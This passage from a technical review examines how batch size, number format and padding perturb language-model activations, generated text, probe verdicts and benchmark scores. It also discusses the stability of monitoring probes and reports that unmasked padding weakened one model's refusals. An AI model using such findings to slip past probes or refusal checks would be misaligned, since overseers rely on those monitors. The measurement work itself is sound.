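At the last prompt token, changing the batch size in bf16 gave a median distance of 0.013 for Llama, 0.010 for Qwen and 0.0049 for Gemma. In fp16, the median distance was 0.0017 for Llama and 0.0013 for Qwen.

For Gemma, converting from fp32 to bf16 at a fixed batch size gave a distance of 0.0044. Changing the batch within bf16 therefore moved the activations about 11 percent further than changing the format did. The two larger models gave similar results, but their fp32 weights did not fit on the L4, so Khatri used an A100 for their fp32 runs. Because this changed the GPU as well as the format, Khatri bases the finding on Gemma alone.

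Changing the batch matters more than changing the format because a comparison between two bf16 runs includes the rounding errors of both, while a comparison between a bf16 run and the nearly exact fp32 run includes the error of only one. If the errors of two bf16 runs were equally large and independent, the distance between the runs would be $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times their distance from the fp32 run. The measured ratio of 1.11 suggests that the two runs share part of their error.

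Cankaya ranks the sources of variation differently, with number format at the top and batch size near the bottom. Cankaya gives no figures for this ranking, and the experiments included weights stored in as few as 4 bits, which are rounded far more coarsely than in bf16. Khatri's measurement is better evidence about bf16, although it comes from one model.

Khatri also tested whether larger batches push activations steadily in one direction. If they did, the distance from a batch of 4 to a batch of 16 would be the sum of the two smaller moves:

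$$d(4,16) \approx d(4,8) + d(8,16).$$

The three distances were about equal in all 224 comparisons outside fp32. At the prompt, assuming that the distances are equal gave a median error of 1.5 percent, compared with 50 percent when assuming that they add. Results at batch size 16 were no further from those at batch size 4 than results at batch size 8 were, which is consistent with the effect on logits staying about the same across batch sizes. The distance grew by a median of only about 1 percent per layer block.

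Gemma did not work in fp16, which has finer steps than bf16 but a smaller range. The largest number fp16 can represent is 65,504, and Gemma's activations exceeded it. At the three deeper recording points every activation became "not a number", as did every logit, on every dataset and at every batch size. Khatri discarded all comparisons that involved these runs.

### Changed tokens and changed verdicts

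In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1 percent of texts. By token 20, the two runs had different tokens for 25 percent of texts. The corresponding figures in fp16 were 0.4 and 3.6 percent. In fp32 the recorded tokens agreed in all 5,610 comparisons for each model.

Khatri then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Developers use probes to monitor language models, for example to detect deception or misuse. Khatri's probes detected either positive film reviews or spam text messages. Khatri trained each probe on activations from batches of 4 in one format and tested it on activations from the other batch sizes and formats. Excluding Gemma in fp16 left 768 probes.

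The probes' accuracy was very stable. At the last prompt token, it changed by at most 0.47 percentage points in any of 1,392 tests. For generated tokens, the largest change was 2.35 points.

Khatri also ran the same probe on activations from two runs of the same text and counted how often the probe's classification changed. The table combines results from all changes of batch size and number format. A text is "diverged" if the two runs differed in at least one recorded token.

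| Activations read at | Verdicts changed, all texts | Same tokens | Diverged | Mean accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, where both runs read identical text, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed. At token 20, 12.9 percent of verdicts changed in pairs whose texts had diverged. These pairs made up about a fifth of the comparisons but accounted for about 96 percent of the changed verdicts. In these pairs, the probe read activations from two different continuations, so a changed verdict was not necessarily a mistake.

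Once the text had diverged, between 12.5 and 15.8 percent of verdicts changed, depending little on which batch or format change had caused the divergence. The 0.15 percent rate among texts with the same tokens may slightly overestimate pure rounding noise, because Khatri recorded tokens at only four positions and two runs could have diverged and then matched again between them.

Accuracy hid most of these changes because they went in both directions. When a two-class probe changes its verdict, it goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Let $r$ be the share of texts that go from right to wrong and $w$ the share that go from wrong to right. Then

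$$\text{verdicts changed} = r + w, \qquad \text{accuracy change} = w - r.$$

If 1.5 percent of verdicts change in one direction and 1.2 percent in the other, 2.7 percent have changed, but accuracy moves by only 0.3 points. These figures are close to the averages at token 20. Khatri found that the change in accuracy understated the share of changed verdicts by a factor of two at the prompt and nine at token 20.

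The probes were also more stable than the model's next-token predictions. At the last prompt token, changing the batch in bf16 altered 0.14 percent of probe verdicts and 2.1 percent of next tokens. Khatri attributes the difference to margins, since a probe separates two classes with a clear boundary, while the model selects from around 100,000 tokens and the top two often have similar scores. A stable probe is therefore weak evidence that the generated text is stable.

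The result may not hold for harder tasks. Spam detection is easy, with probe accuracies between 91 and 99 percent. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because their margins are smaller. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so it is unclear how a change of 0.47 points compares with the effect of retraining with a different random seed.

### The factor of eight

Both studies found that changing the batch has about eight times as much effect in bf16 as in fp16. The ratio was 7.9 for the standard deviation of the top-two gap, and for activations it was 7.8 in Llama and 7.7 in Qwen. The studies used different models and batch sizes and measured different quantities, so their agreement is good evidence that the three extra fraction bits of fp16 account for the difference.

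Kasa and colleagues also found that text classifiers' outputs changed more in bf16 than in fp16. Converting GPT-2 from fp32 to fp16 changed none of its 192 labels, while converting it to bf16 changed two.

Yashwanth (2025) found a much smaller ratio in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*. In multiplications of random matrices, with one input either alone or in a batch of 16, the noise in bf16 was 2.2 times that in fp16.

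The likely reason is that this was a single operation. Suppose two orders of addition give fp32 totals that differ by a small amount $e$. After rounding to a grid with step $s$, a fraction of about $e/s$ of the pairs differ by a whole step and the rest are equal. The root-mean-square difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{e}{s} \cdot s^2} = \sqrt{e\,s}.$$

A step eight times larger should therefore increase the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, which is much closer to the measured 2.2. In a full model, later layers start from values that already differ by whole steps, so the final perturbation grows in proportion to the step size, not its square root.

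Yashwanth also found no change in which output was largest across 10,000 trials, although a model of independent Gaussian noise predicted changes in 1.36 percent of bf16 trials. Yashwanth concludes that the errors are correlated. But rare jumps of a whole step could also explain the result, because the top two outputs would hardly ever be among those that jumped. The measure of correlation is also weak, because it sums the absolute values of about a million estimated covariances, and estimation error alone would make that sum positive.

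### Why fp32 matched exactly in some cases

In Khatri's study, changing the batch size in fp32 left at least 99.9 percent of Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations bit-identical. None of Gemma's were bit-identical, but the relative distance between them was only about 0.0000005. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's fp32 run, batching changed the top-two gap at about 95 percent of steps.

fp32 makes rounding errors smaller but does not fix the order of addition, which still depends on the shape and the GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* gives an example of a common rule that splits a sum so as to keep all the processors busy. For the same multiplication, it chose two parts on an A100, eight on an L40S and sixteen on an H100.

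That study also tested NVIDIA's matrix library in fp32 on batches of 1 to 64 rows. At eleven of twelve batch sizes, the first row's result differed from its result when it was computed alone. This also happened on the A100, where Khatri found exact matches.

The number of rows probably explains the difference. Khatri's 128-token prompts gave 512, 1,024 and 2,048 rows in batches of 4, 8 and 16, which may be enough for the library to use the same order each time. During generation, the same batches had only 4, 8 and 16 rows, and the exact matches disappeared for Llama and Qwen as well. In the median comparison, only 0.02 percent of texts had identical activations. The differences were still too small to change any recorded token.

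Row counts don't explain why Gemma had no exact matches at the prompt, because its prompts had the same numbers of rows. Gemma ran on an L4 and the other two models ran on an A100, so either the GPU or the model's dimensions could be responsible.

Teams that rely on fp32 should also check that the GPU is using it. Many NVIDIA GPUs run nominal fp32 multiplications in TF32, a format that keeps only 10 fraction bits, unless the program turns TF32 off.

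### Hardware, batches and models tested

Nearly all of these measurements come from runs on a single NVIDIA GPU, either a T4, an L4 or an A100. The batches were small for a production server, with at most 64 sequences in one study and 16 in the other. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty made their most detailed measurements on a model with half a billion parameters. They also tested two models with 7 billion parameters and found flip rates of 1.04 and 0.42 percent, but they loaded the weights in 4 bits, which changes the arithmetic. Khatri's largest models had 8 billion parameters. Neither study establishes the size of the perturbation in much larger models or in models spread over many GPUs.

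Less detailed measurements give similar rates. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared prompts run alone and in a batch of 50 in bf16. The largest change in any logit averaged 0.28, and the chosen token changed for 1.0 percent of prompts. *MarginGate* (2026) found that the chosen token changed at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of generation steps across five models. *CertiSum* (2026) used an AMD GPU to generate 64 tokens for each of 32 questions with Qwen3-8B in bf16. Batches of four changed three of the 32 answers, while repeated runs matched exactly. The effect is therefore not specific to NVIDIA hardware, although 32 questions are too few to estimate its rate well.

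Flip rates also depend on the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the top-two gap was below 4 at 87.6 percent of steps when a small base model predicted ordinary prose, and at 40.9 percent when an instruction-tuned model answered questions. A flip rate measured on Wikipedia articles is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on a benchmark, even for the same model on the same GPU.

Both main studies also kept the length of every input fixed, so neither measured what happens when padding changes along with the batch. Eltahir and colleagues batched spans of different lengths, so the median shift of 0.25 in their option scores may combine the effects of batching and padding.

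## Experiments on padding

Padding can change a result in two ways. When the program hides the filler tokens from the model and numbers the real tokens correctly, padding changes only the shape of the computation, and therefore the rounding. When a bug in the program breaks either step, the model processes filler as if it were text or receives the real tokens at the wrong positions, and a more precise number format does not fix this. Papers call both padding effects, although evidence about one is of little use for understanding the other.

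### Masks, positions and the side of the padding

Suppose a program pads "The capital of France is" from five tokens to eight to batch it with a longer prompt. The table shows the result with the padding tokens on the left.

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | filler | filler | filler | The | capital | of | France | is |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
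| Position, counting columns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Position, counting real tokens | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The attention layers should use only the columns that the mask marks with a 1. For every other column, the program replaces the attention score $s_j$ with minus infinity or a very large negative number, so $e^{s_j}$ is zero and the column gets no weight. If the mask is missing and all eight columns have equal scores, each real token gets a weight of 1/8 instead of 1/5, and padding makes up 3/8 of the average.

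The side of the padding matters because a model that generates text takes its next-token logits from the last token of the prompt. With padding on the right, the last column of a short prompt holds filler, so the program has to look up where the real text ends, and new tokens come after the filler. Programs that generate text therefore usually pad on the left, which makes them depend more on the mask. Each token in these models attends only to earlier ones, so without the mask, filler before the prompt can affect the prompt's activations, but filler after it can't.

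Adding three padding tokens to the left of a five-token prompt also moves the real tokens three columns to the right. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token according to its position. If the program counts padding columns as positions, the first real token, "The", gets the vector for position 3 instead of position 0, and the model receives a different input. Newer models such as Qwen3 use rotary positions, where position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens, so moving the whole prompt changes nothing. The distances can still change if the program mixes the two ways of counting, for example by numbering the prompt from 0 to 4 and then giving the first generated token position 8 instead of 5.

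Kasa and colleagues proved that, in exact arithmetic, padding leaves the logits unchanged under five conditions. Position information must stay the same when all the real tokens move together. The mask must exclude filler from every attention and averaging step. The program must read the output at the same real token and consistently number the tokens stored from earlier steps. Nothing else may depend on a token's column. If all five conditions hold, any remaining difference in the logits comes from rounding.

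Kasa and colleagues found that the effect of padding on text classifiers depends on how the model assigns positions. Changing the padded width changed 20.1 percent of 176,778 labels from left-padded GPT-2 classifiers that counted columns to assign positions, but none of 29,463 labels from left-padded Qwen3 classifiers. All of these models masked the padding. The changes disappeared when the researchers made GPT-2 classifiers count real tokens instead, and returned when they forced models trained to count real tokens to count columns.

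### Correctly masked padding

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) measured how often padding changes a model's generated text when the mask and positions are correct. They ran Qwen3-0.6B in bf16 on an RTX 4090 GPU, with greedy decoding and at most 128 new tokens. The prompts were arithmetic word problems and school science questions. In the reference run, the model processed each prompt alone and without padding, then generated one token per pass.

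They compared this reference with three other ways of running the same prompts. In one, they padded each prompt on the left to a multiple of 64 tokens, with a mask and explicit position numbers. In another, they ran four left-padded prompts together. In the last, the model checked four guessed tokens in a single pass, a technique called speculative decoding that speeds up generation.

| Run | Outputs that differ from the reference | Median position of the first difference |
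|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun of the reference | 0 of 60 | – |
| Padded to a multiple of 64 | 102 of 150 | 34 |
| Batch of four, with padding | 104 of 150 | 44 |
| Four guessed tokens per pass | 90 of 150 | 62 |

Padding a single prompt changed about as many outputs as running it in a padded batch. The batch of four combines batching with padding, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batching. Padding changed 33 of 45 outputs for the larger Qwen3-1.7B and 32 of 45 for the smaller model on the same prompts.

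The texts diverged only where the model's top two logits were close. Khan and Kumar R pooled the 296 points where padding, batching or guessed tokens first changed the text, and checked the gap between the top two logits in the reference run at each. The median gap at these points was 0.125, or one grid step, and the largest was 0.375. The median over all positions was 3.12. The top two logits were exactly tied at 39 percent of these points, compared with 1.5 percent of all positions.

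In one arithmetic answer, after the words "Two-thirds of the remainder are to", the reference continued with "her" and the padded run with "family". The gap between the top two logits was 0.25 in the reference and zero in the padded run, so padding had produced a tie, and the rest of the text depended on how the software broke the tie.

Near-ties are common enough for this to happen in most outputs. In a separate test, Khan and Kumar R fed the model the reference text and counted the positions at which the top token changed. A padded pass over the whole text changed it at 46 of 5,253 positions, or 0.88 percent. If changes at different positions were independent, the share of 125-token outputs with at least one would be

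$$1 - (1 - 0.0088)^{125} \approx 0.67,$$

close to the 68 percent that they observed. The close match is partly luck, because this test used only arithmetic problems, which diverge less often than the science questions. With four guessed tokens per pass, 41 percent of arithmetic outputs changed, compared with 78 percent of science outputs. Gaps of 0.25 or less were also about twice as common in the science answers.

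The same test suggests that filler affects the results only by changing the shape. A pass over the whole text without padding changed the top token at 43 positions, almost as many as the padded pass. The padded results were also no less accurate. Khan and Kumar R compared each bf16 run with an unpadded fp32 run of the same model over 5,380 positions. The top token differed from fp32 at 34 positions in the reference run and 29 in the padded run. A masking bug would probably have pushed the padded run further from fp32.

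Khan and Kumar R also checked whether the changed texts gave different final answers by searching the science outputs for the first stated option letter. Padding changed 64 of the 77 science outputs. Of those, 53 stated a letter in both versions, and the letter differed in two. For the batch of four, the letter differed in none of 56 cases. Most of the changes therefore affected the wording of an explanation, at least in the part of the text they examined.

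Most outputs reached the 128-token limit, and most arithmetic answers stopped before the final number, so Khan and Kumar R didn't compare the arithmetic answers. The stated letters matched the correct answer in only 22 of 65 cases, both with and without padding. Random guessing among four options would get about 16. The model may be poor at these questions, but the search may also have picked up letters that weren't the model's answers, in which case the comparison could have missed real changes.

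Rounding differences may not appear at all in a simpler output, such as a reward model's score. Before comparing the speed of different padding policies, *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) confirmed that padding did not change its reward model's score. A reward model rates a finished answer in one pass, so rounding cannot change a token and alter the text that follows.

### Filler that the mask does not hide

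In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) studied how padding affects results when it is masked incorrectly. They put up to 128 padding tokens in front of each prompt and deliberately set the mask to mark them as real text. They tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

They chose this setup because the mistake is easy to make. In Hugging Face's transformers library, leaving out the attention mask can cause the model to process padding as text. Padding on the right or using the end-of-text token as padding can corrupt generated text.

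Himelstein and colleagues measured how padding affects activations by comparing 128 prompts with and without it. They computed the cosine similarity between the padded and unpadded activations at each layer, then averaged it over layers and prompts. The similarity is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. It dropped clearly in both Llama 2 models and in two small Qwen models. It dropped less in newer Llama models and least in the Gemma models.

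Output quality followed a similar pattern. Himelstein and colleagues had the models answer 128 questions and scored the answers by their similarity to reference answers in wording and meaning. Scores dropped sharply with four or more padding tokens in the two Llama 2 models and in Qwen-1.8B. Two other Qwen models also lost much of their quality, while Gemma's scores stayed high and sometimes rose.

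Llama-2-7B answered the question "Are you a human?" sensibly with up to four unmasked padding tokens. With eight it returned an empty answer, and with sixteen or more it produced disconnected words and digits. Unmasked padding also weakened a newer Llama model's refusal of harmful requests.

Himelstein and colleagues conclude that padding is a risk to robustness and that programs must always mask it. Their results support the need for a correct mask, but they don't show that correctly masked padding has the effects they measured, because every padded run left the padding visible to the model. The study therefore isn't evidence that ordinary batching degrades answers, since those effects came from a masking bug rather than from rounding.

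The stability of the newer models also makes a missing mask harder for researchers to notice. Because the models' answers remain fluent instead of turning into strings of digits, the bug can stay in an evaluation and shift its scores by a moderate amount.

### A test that separates rounding from a bug

A researcher can tell the two effects apart by making the same comparison in bf16 and then in fp32, with TF32 turned off. In each precision, she runs prompts of different lengths alone, without padding, and records the logits at the last real token. She then adds padding, runs the prompts again and finds the largest change in any logit.

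If the difference comes from rounding, it should shrink by orders of magnitude in fp32. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batching experiment, the perturbation was about 7,000 times smaller in fp32 than in bf16. At that ratio, a change of 0.25 in bf16 would fall to about 0.00004. If the padding tokens enter the computation, the change should stay near 0.25, because fp32 reduces only the rounding error. When both effects are present, the difference remaining in fp32 is approximately the error from the padding tokens.

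Kasa and colleagues found that in fp32, changing only the batch shape altered none of 226,104 labels and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. They also trained a classifier without position information, so that padding could affect only its rounding. Changing the padded width moved its logits by at most 0.0000076 and changed no labels. In the GPT-2 classifiers that numbered token positions by column, however, padding still changed about a fifth of the labels in fp32.

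Rounding changes a label only when the top two scores are close, so the gap between them is a second clue to whether a bug caused the change, and is especially useful if a model is too large to run in fp32. In 3.65 million comparisons on the classifiers, changing the number format or moving from a GPU to a processor that used 8-bit integers changed no label when the gap was at least 4. Changing the padding altered 363 of about 121,000 labels with gaps that wide, all of them in models with the position problem. A changed label at a wide gap is therefore strong evidence of a bug, but one at a narrow gap could come from rounding or from a mild bug, which would also show up there first.

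Another check is to keep the amount of padding fixed and replace the filler token with a different one. If the mask works and the layers process sequences separately, the logits should be identical to the last bit, even in bf16, because the shape has not changed and the filler gets no attention weight. Any difference suggests that the filler is affecting the logits. This check can't detect wrong position numbers, since those are the same in both runs.

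The fp32 test can also miss a bug. Some fast attention kernels accept only 16-bit numbers, so the fp32 run may use a different kernel. A masking error in the 16-bit kernel would then disappear in fp32 and look like rounding. The filler check avoids this problem because it runs in the original format.

Stable labels alone do not show that a repair has worked. Kasa and colleagues corrected the position numbers of GPT-2 classifiers without retraining them, and padding then changed only one of 29,463 labels. But five of the fifteen models now gave every input the same label. Kasa and colleagues recommend also checking that predictions stay accurate and varied, and running a deliberately vulnerable model to confirm that the test can detect the problem. For example, a researcher testing for a missing mask can remove the mask and check whether the test detects a difference.

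Implementation errors and rounding can both change outputs in the same system. Khan and Kumar R describe earlier work on speculative decoding in batches that traced corrupted outputs to misaligned positions, masks and stored tokens. After fixing these errors, the earlier researchers found that 95 percent of outputs at batch size eight matched ordinary decoding exactly, and they attributed the remaining mismatches to rounding. If they had attributed all the original mismatches to rounding, they would have left the bugs in place.

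### When one arm has longer prompts

Padding can bias an experiment if it differs between the groups being compared. Suppose one group uses 100-token prompts and the other adds a 40-token instruction to each. If a batch mixes the two groups, only the shorter prompts get padding, 40 tokens each. A masking bug would then harm results only for the shorter prompts, and the instruction would seem to help. If each group has its own batches, neither needs this padding, but the batches with the instruction are 40 tokens wider, so rounding can differ systematically between the groups.

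Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, describes a padding problem in a study of computer-aided design. Xiao trained a code model with 1.5 billion parameters to complete programs that draw solid parts. In some arms, a short header before the program listed features of the part, such as "circle" or "thin". The score was the share of intended features that the finished part contained. A model trained without headers scored 0.406 on average, while a model given another program's header as plain text scored 0.325. Headers make prompts longer, so the amount of left padding differed between the arms.

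Xiao generated the same completions in batches of 8 and 32 and found that 78 percent of the texts were identical. When the prompts had equal length and needed no padding, all 32 texts matched. Xiao concludes that left padding, not the number of sequences, caused the differences. The evidence is limited because the equal-length test also used a different model, used less varied prompts and started from a different share of each program. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batch size changed results without padding, although not at every shape.

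Xiao then measured the effect on the score, using 64 programs from a single arm with correct headers.

| Comparison with batches of 8 | Programs whose score changed | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun in batches of 8 | 0 of 64 | 0 |
| Batches of 16 | 2 of 64 | −0.0234 |
| Batches of 32 | 2 of 64 | +0.0078 |

The small number of changes and their mixed direction look more like rounding than a bug, although Xiao did not repeat the comparison in fp32. If the changes are random, the larger shift would shrink to about 0.009 with the 400 programs of the main experiment:

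$$0.0234 \times \sqrt{64/400} \approx 0.009.$$

This is well below the gap of 0.081 between the two arms. But the calculation does not cover a systematic difference in padding, and averaging over more programs would not remove one. Xiao says that a measurement in one arm can't settle whether padding interacts with the header, and lists a rerun with a batch size of one as future work.

A rough worst-case estimate suggests that padding is unlikely to explain the whole result. If different padding changed 2 of 64 scores, each from 1 to 0, the mean would drop by 0.031, less than half of the observed gap. But with only 64 programs, the true share of changed scores could be around 10 percent, so padding could still be the cause. Padding is less of a problem for Xiao's comparison between correct and wrong headers, because the wrong headers are the same set assigned to different programs, which gives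 prompts in the two arms the same average length.

Researchers can reduce the confound by padding both arms of an experiment to the same width and using the same batch size. Kasa and colleagues kept the padded width fixed when they changed which texts shared a batch, so that the new texts could not alter the batch's shape. *CoRun* similarly uses padding to keep its decode batches at a constant size.

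Noise can still differ between texts padded to the same width. Kasa and colleagues cut 256 film reviews to between 32 and 256 real tokens, padded them all to a width of 256, and ran a GPT-2 classifier on them in bf16 with batch sizes of 1 and 32. The largest change in any logit rose from 0.41 for the shortest texts to 1.53 for the longest, and the number of changed labels rose from two to seven. This classifier adds up a score for every token it reads, so its errors can accumulate more than in a model that takes its answer from a single position. For a classifier of this kind, a noise floor measured on the shorter texts would be too low for the longer ones.

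## Effects on generated text and benchmark scores

Under greedy decoding, rounding can change a benchmark score only through a token flip, and the text that follows the flip may or may not give a different answer. Studies have measured the effect at four points along the way:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of steps at which the top token changes when both runs have the same preceding text |
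| Divergence rate | Share of texts that differ at any point |
| Answer-change rate | Share of questions whose final answer changes |
| Score change | Difference between the two benchmark scores |

The same two runs can have a flip rate below 1 percent, a divergence rate above 80 percent and a score change of one point, so calling a model's output "unstable" means little without specifying the rate.

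### From token flips to different texts

Suppose every step has the same probability $f$ of a flip, independently of the other steps. Two texts of $T$ tokens then diverge with probability

$$D = 1 - (1-f)^T.$$

If each token independently has a 0.5 percent chance of flipping, the probability of at least one flip in 128 tokens is $1 - 0.995^{128} \approx 0.47$. The probability is 14 percent for 30 tokens and over 99 percent for 1,000.

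Real texts tend to diverge less often than the formula predicts, because some contain more near-ties than others. If half the texts had a flip rate of 0.9 percent and the other half 0.1 percent, the average would still be 0.5 percent, but only 40 percent of all the texts would diverge within 128 tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt with Qwen3-235B and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. If each token had a 0.5 percent chance of differing from a reference text, about 40 percent of the completions would have diverged from it by that point. The opening probably contained no near-ties between candidate tokens, so every batch produced the same text. The completions then split repeatedly, since 80 distinct texts require 79 splits if each split is two-way. Where the completions can split depends on the prompt, so the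 divergence rate on one prompt is weak evidence of the rate on others.

Changing the number format also makes texts diverge. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bf16 with fp16 on the same GPU, mostly at batch size one. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 49 and 100 percent of texts diverged, although repeated runs within one format matched exactly. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 answers to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark diverged within 256 tokens. In 30 of those 59 cases, the top two logits were exactly tied in bf16 where the texts split. The two versions differed in length in 24 cases, by up to 236 tokens.

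The divergence rate also depends on how many runs a study compares. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, used 12 configurations that combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two of the four models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and could generate up to 32,768 tokens. The other two could generate up to 2,048.

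Yuan and colleagues counted a question as diverged if any of its 12 texts differed from the others. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 99.6 percent of the 500 maths problems in MATH500 diverged in bf16, 86 percent in fp16 and 5.8 percent in fp32. Any two of the 12 configurations would have diverged on fewer questions, so these figures are not comparable with those of Du and colleagues, who compared two runs.

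### When different texts give the same answer

Yuan and colleagues report the next-word probabilities at one point where two texts generated in bf16 diverge. In one configuration, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is one bf16 grid step for logits between 16 and 32, and the second to a gap of zero or nearly zero. A model can continue with either word and still do the same calculation.

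Du and colleagues' results show how often the outcome stays the same when the precision changes from bf16 to fp16. HumanEval is a set of programming problems whose solutions are marked automatically by running the code.

| Model and benchmark | Texts that diverged | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, GSM8K | 59% | 42% (final number) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 82% | 19% (right or wrong) |
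| Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval | 74% | 2.4% (test result) |

The outcomes in the last column are not equally sensitive. A final number can change from one wrong value to another without affecting the score. Such changes must account for most of TinyLlama's 42 percent, because the model solved only 2.3 percent of the GSM8K problems in a larger run. A test result is less sensitive because it is only pass or fail, and two programs with different variable names or a different order of steps can both pass.

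Du and colleagues found that digits were over-represented by a factor of eight among the flipped tokens, and a changed digit partway through a calculation is likely to change the result. In Khan and Kumar R's padding experiment, by contrast, the answer letter stayed the same in almost all of the changed science texts.

Scoring programs sometimes give an answer a different label when only its wording has changed. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching affects a model's refusals of harmful requests. Three models with one to three billion parameters answered safety prompts and ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, using greedy decoding and batch sizes from 1 to 32. An automatic scorer's label changed for 0.51 percent of the safety prompts and 0.14 percent of the ordinary questions, which suggested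 that batching affects refusals in particular.

Kadadekar then read 63 of the candidate cases and judged that 17 were real changes of behaviour and 46 were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals that the scorer had misclassified. This lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16 percent, close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary questions. Only one person reviewed the cases, so the corrected figure is approximate, but the correction removes most of the evidence that refusals are especially fragile.

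A larger test with 15 models supports the same conclusion. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as the labels of ordinary questions, and more answers changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent across models. Models whose text changed more often under batching also had more safety labels change, with a correlation of 0.91.

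Batching accounts for at least part of these small rates. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. Using the standard kernels of vLLM, a widely used serving program, 22 labels changed again, but no labels or text changed with batch-invariant kernels on the same GPU.

### From changed answers to a changed score

As with Khatri's probes, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel in the average. In the comparison of Qwen2.5-3B on 100 GSM8K problems, nine were correct only in bf16 and ten only in fp16. The scores were therefore 27 percent in bf16 and 28 percent in fp16, although the results differed on 19 problems.

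The cancellation was partly luck. If each of the 19 changes is equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ problems. A different set of 100 problems could easily have moved the score by four points. More generally, if a share $q$ of $N$ questions changes and the directions are random, the standard deviation of the score change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{N}}.$$

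With the same 19 percent, it would be 1.9 points on a benchmark of 500 questions and 8 points on one of 30.

The table gives the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 configurations Yuan and colleagues tested. AIME'24 is a set of 30 math competition problems, and LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark with three levels of difficulty. The second column comes from the fp32 runs on A100 GPUs.

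| Benchmark | Accuracy in fp32 | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 43% | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 87% | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 74% | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 30–31% | 2.28 | 2.21 | 0.44 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 5–6% | 1.19 | 1.98 | 0.42 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest value as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". That figure is a standard deviation, so the full range is wider. Across the six A100 configurations alone, the bf16 score on AIME'24 ranged from 11 to 16 correct answers out of 30, while the fp32 score was 13 every time. If the scores of two configurations vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of $9.15 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 13$ points. Two models that score ten points apart on AIME'24, each in one greedy bf16 run on different hardware, may not differ in ability.

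Some of these comparisons change only the batch size. On four A100s, increasing the batch size from 8 to 16 raised the bf16 score from 13 to 16 problems on AIME'24 and from 85.4 to 88.6 percent on MATH500. On two A100s, the same change left the AIME'24 score unchanged and lowered the MATH500 score from 87.0 to 86.2 percent. Batch size therefore affected the scores, but not in a consistent direction.

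AIME'24 varies so much partly because it is small. To compare benchmarks of different sizes, one can turn the formula around. If a single configuration has standard deviation $s$, two of them differ with variance $2s^2$, so the share of questions that change between right and wrong is about

$$q = 2Ns^2.$$

For bf16 this gives about 50 percent on AIME'24, 11 percent on MATH500, and, on LiveCodeBench, 10 percent for easy problems, 21 percent for medium and 3.5 percent for hard. Judging by the possible scores, LiveCodeBench has 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard problems. A standard deviation estimated from 12 values is uncertain by about a fifth, and the shares are uncertain by about two fifths, so only large differences between the shares are meaningful.

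The table only partly supports Yuan and colleagues' inference that the effect grows with problem complexity. Results vary more on the medium programming problems than on the easy ones, but in bf16 they vary least on the hard ones, probably because the model fails nearly all of those however its text changes. The share of changed answers seems to be highest where the model succeeds about half the time.

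For this model, fp16 is also hardly more stable than bf16 outside AIME'24, although its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. With fp16, outputs still diverge on 86 percent of MATH500 questions, and once they diverge, the size of the original error no longer matters, as Khatri's probes also showed. Fp16 helps more when it prevents divergence. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers, it lowered the divergence rate on MATH500 from 90 to 38 percent and the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.83 to 0.36 points.

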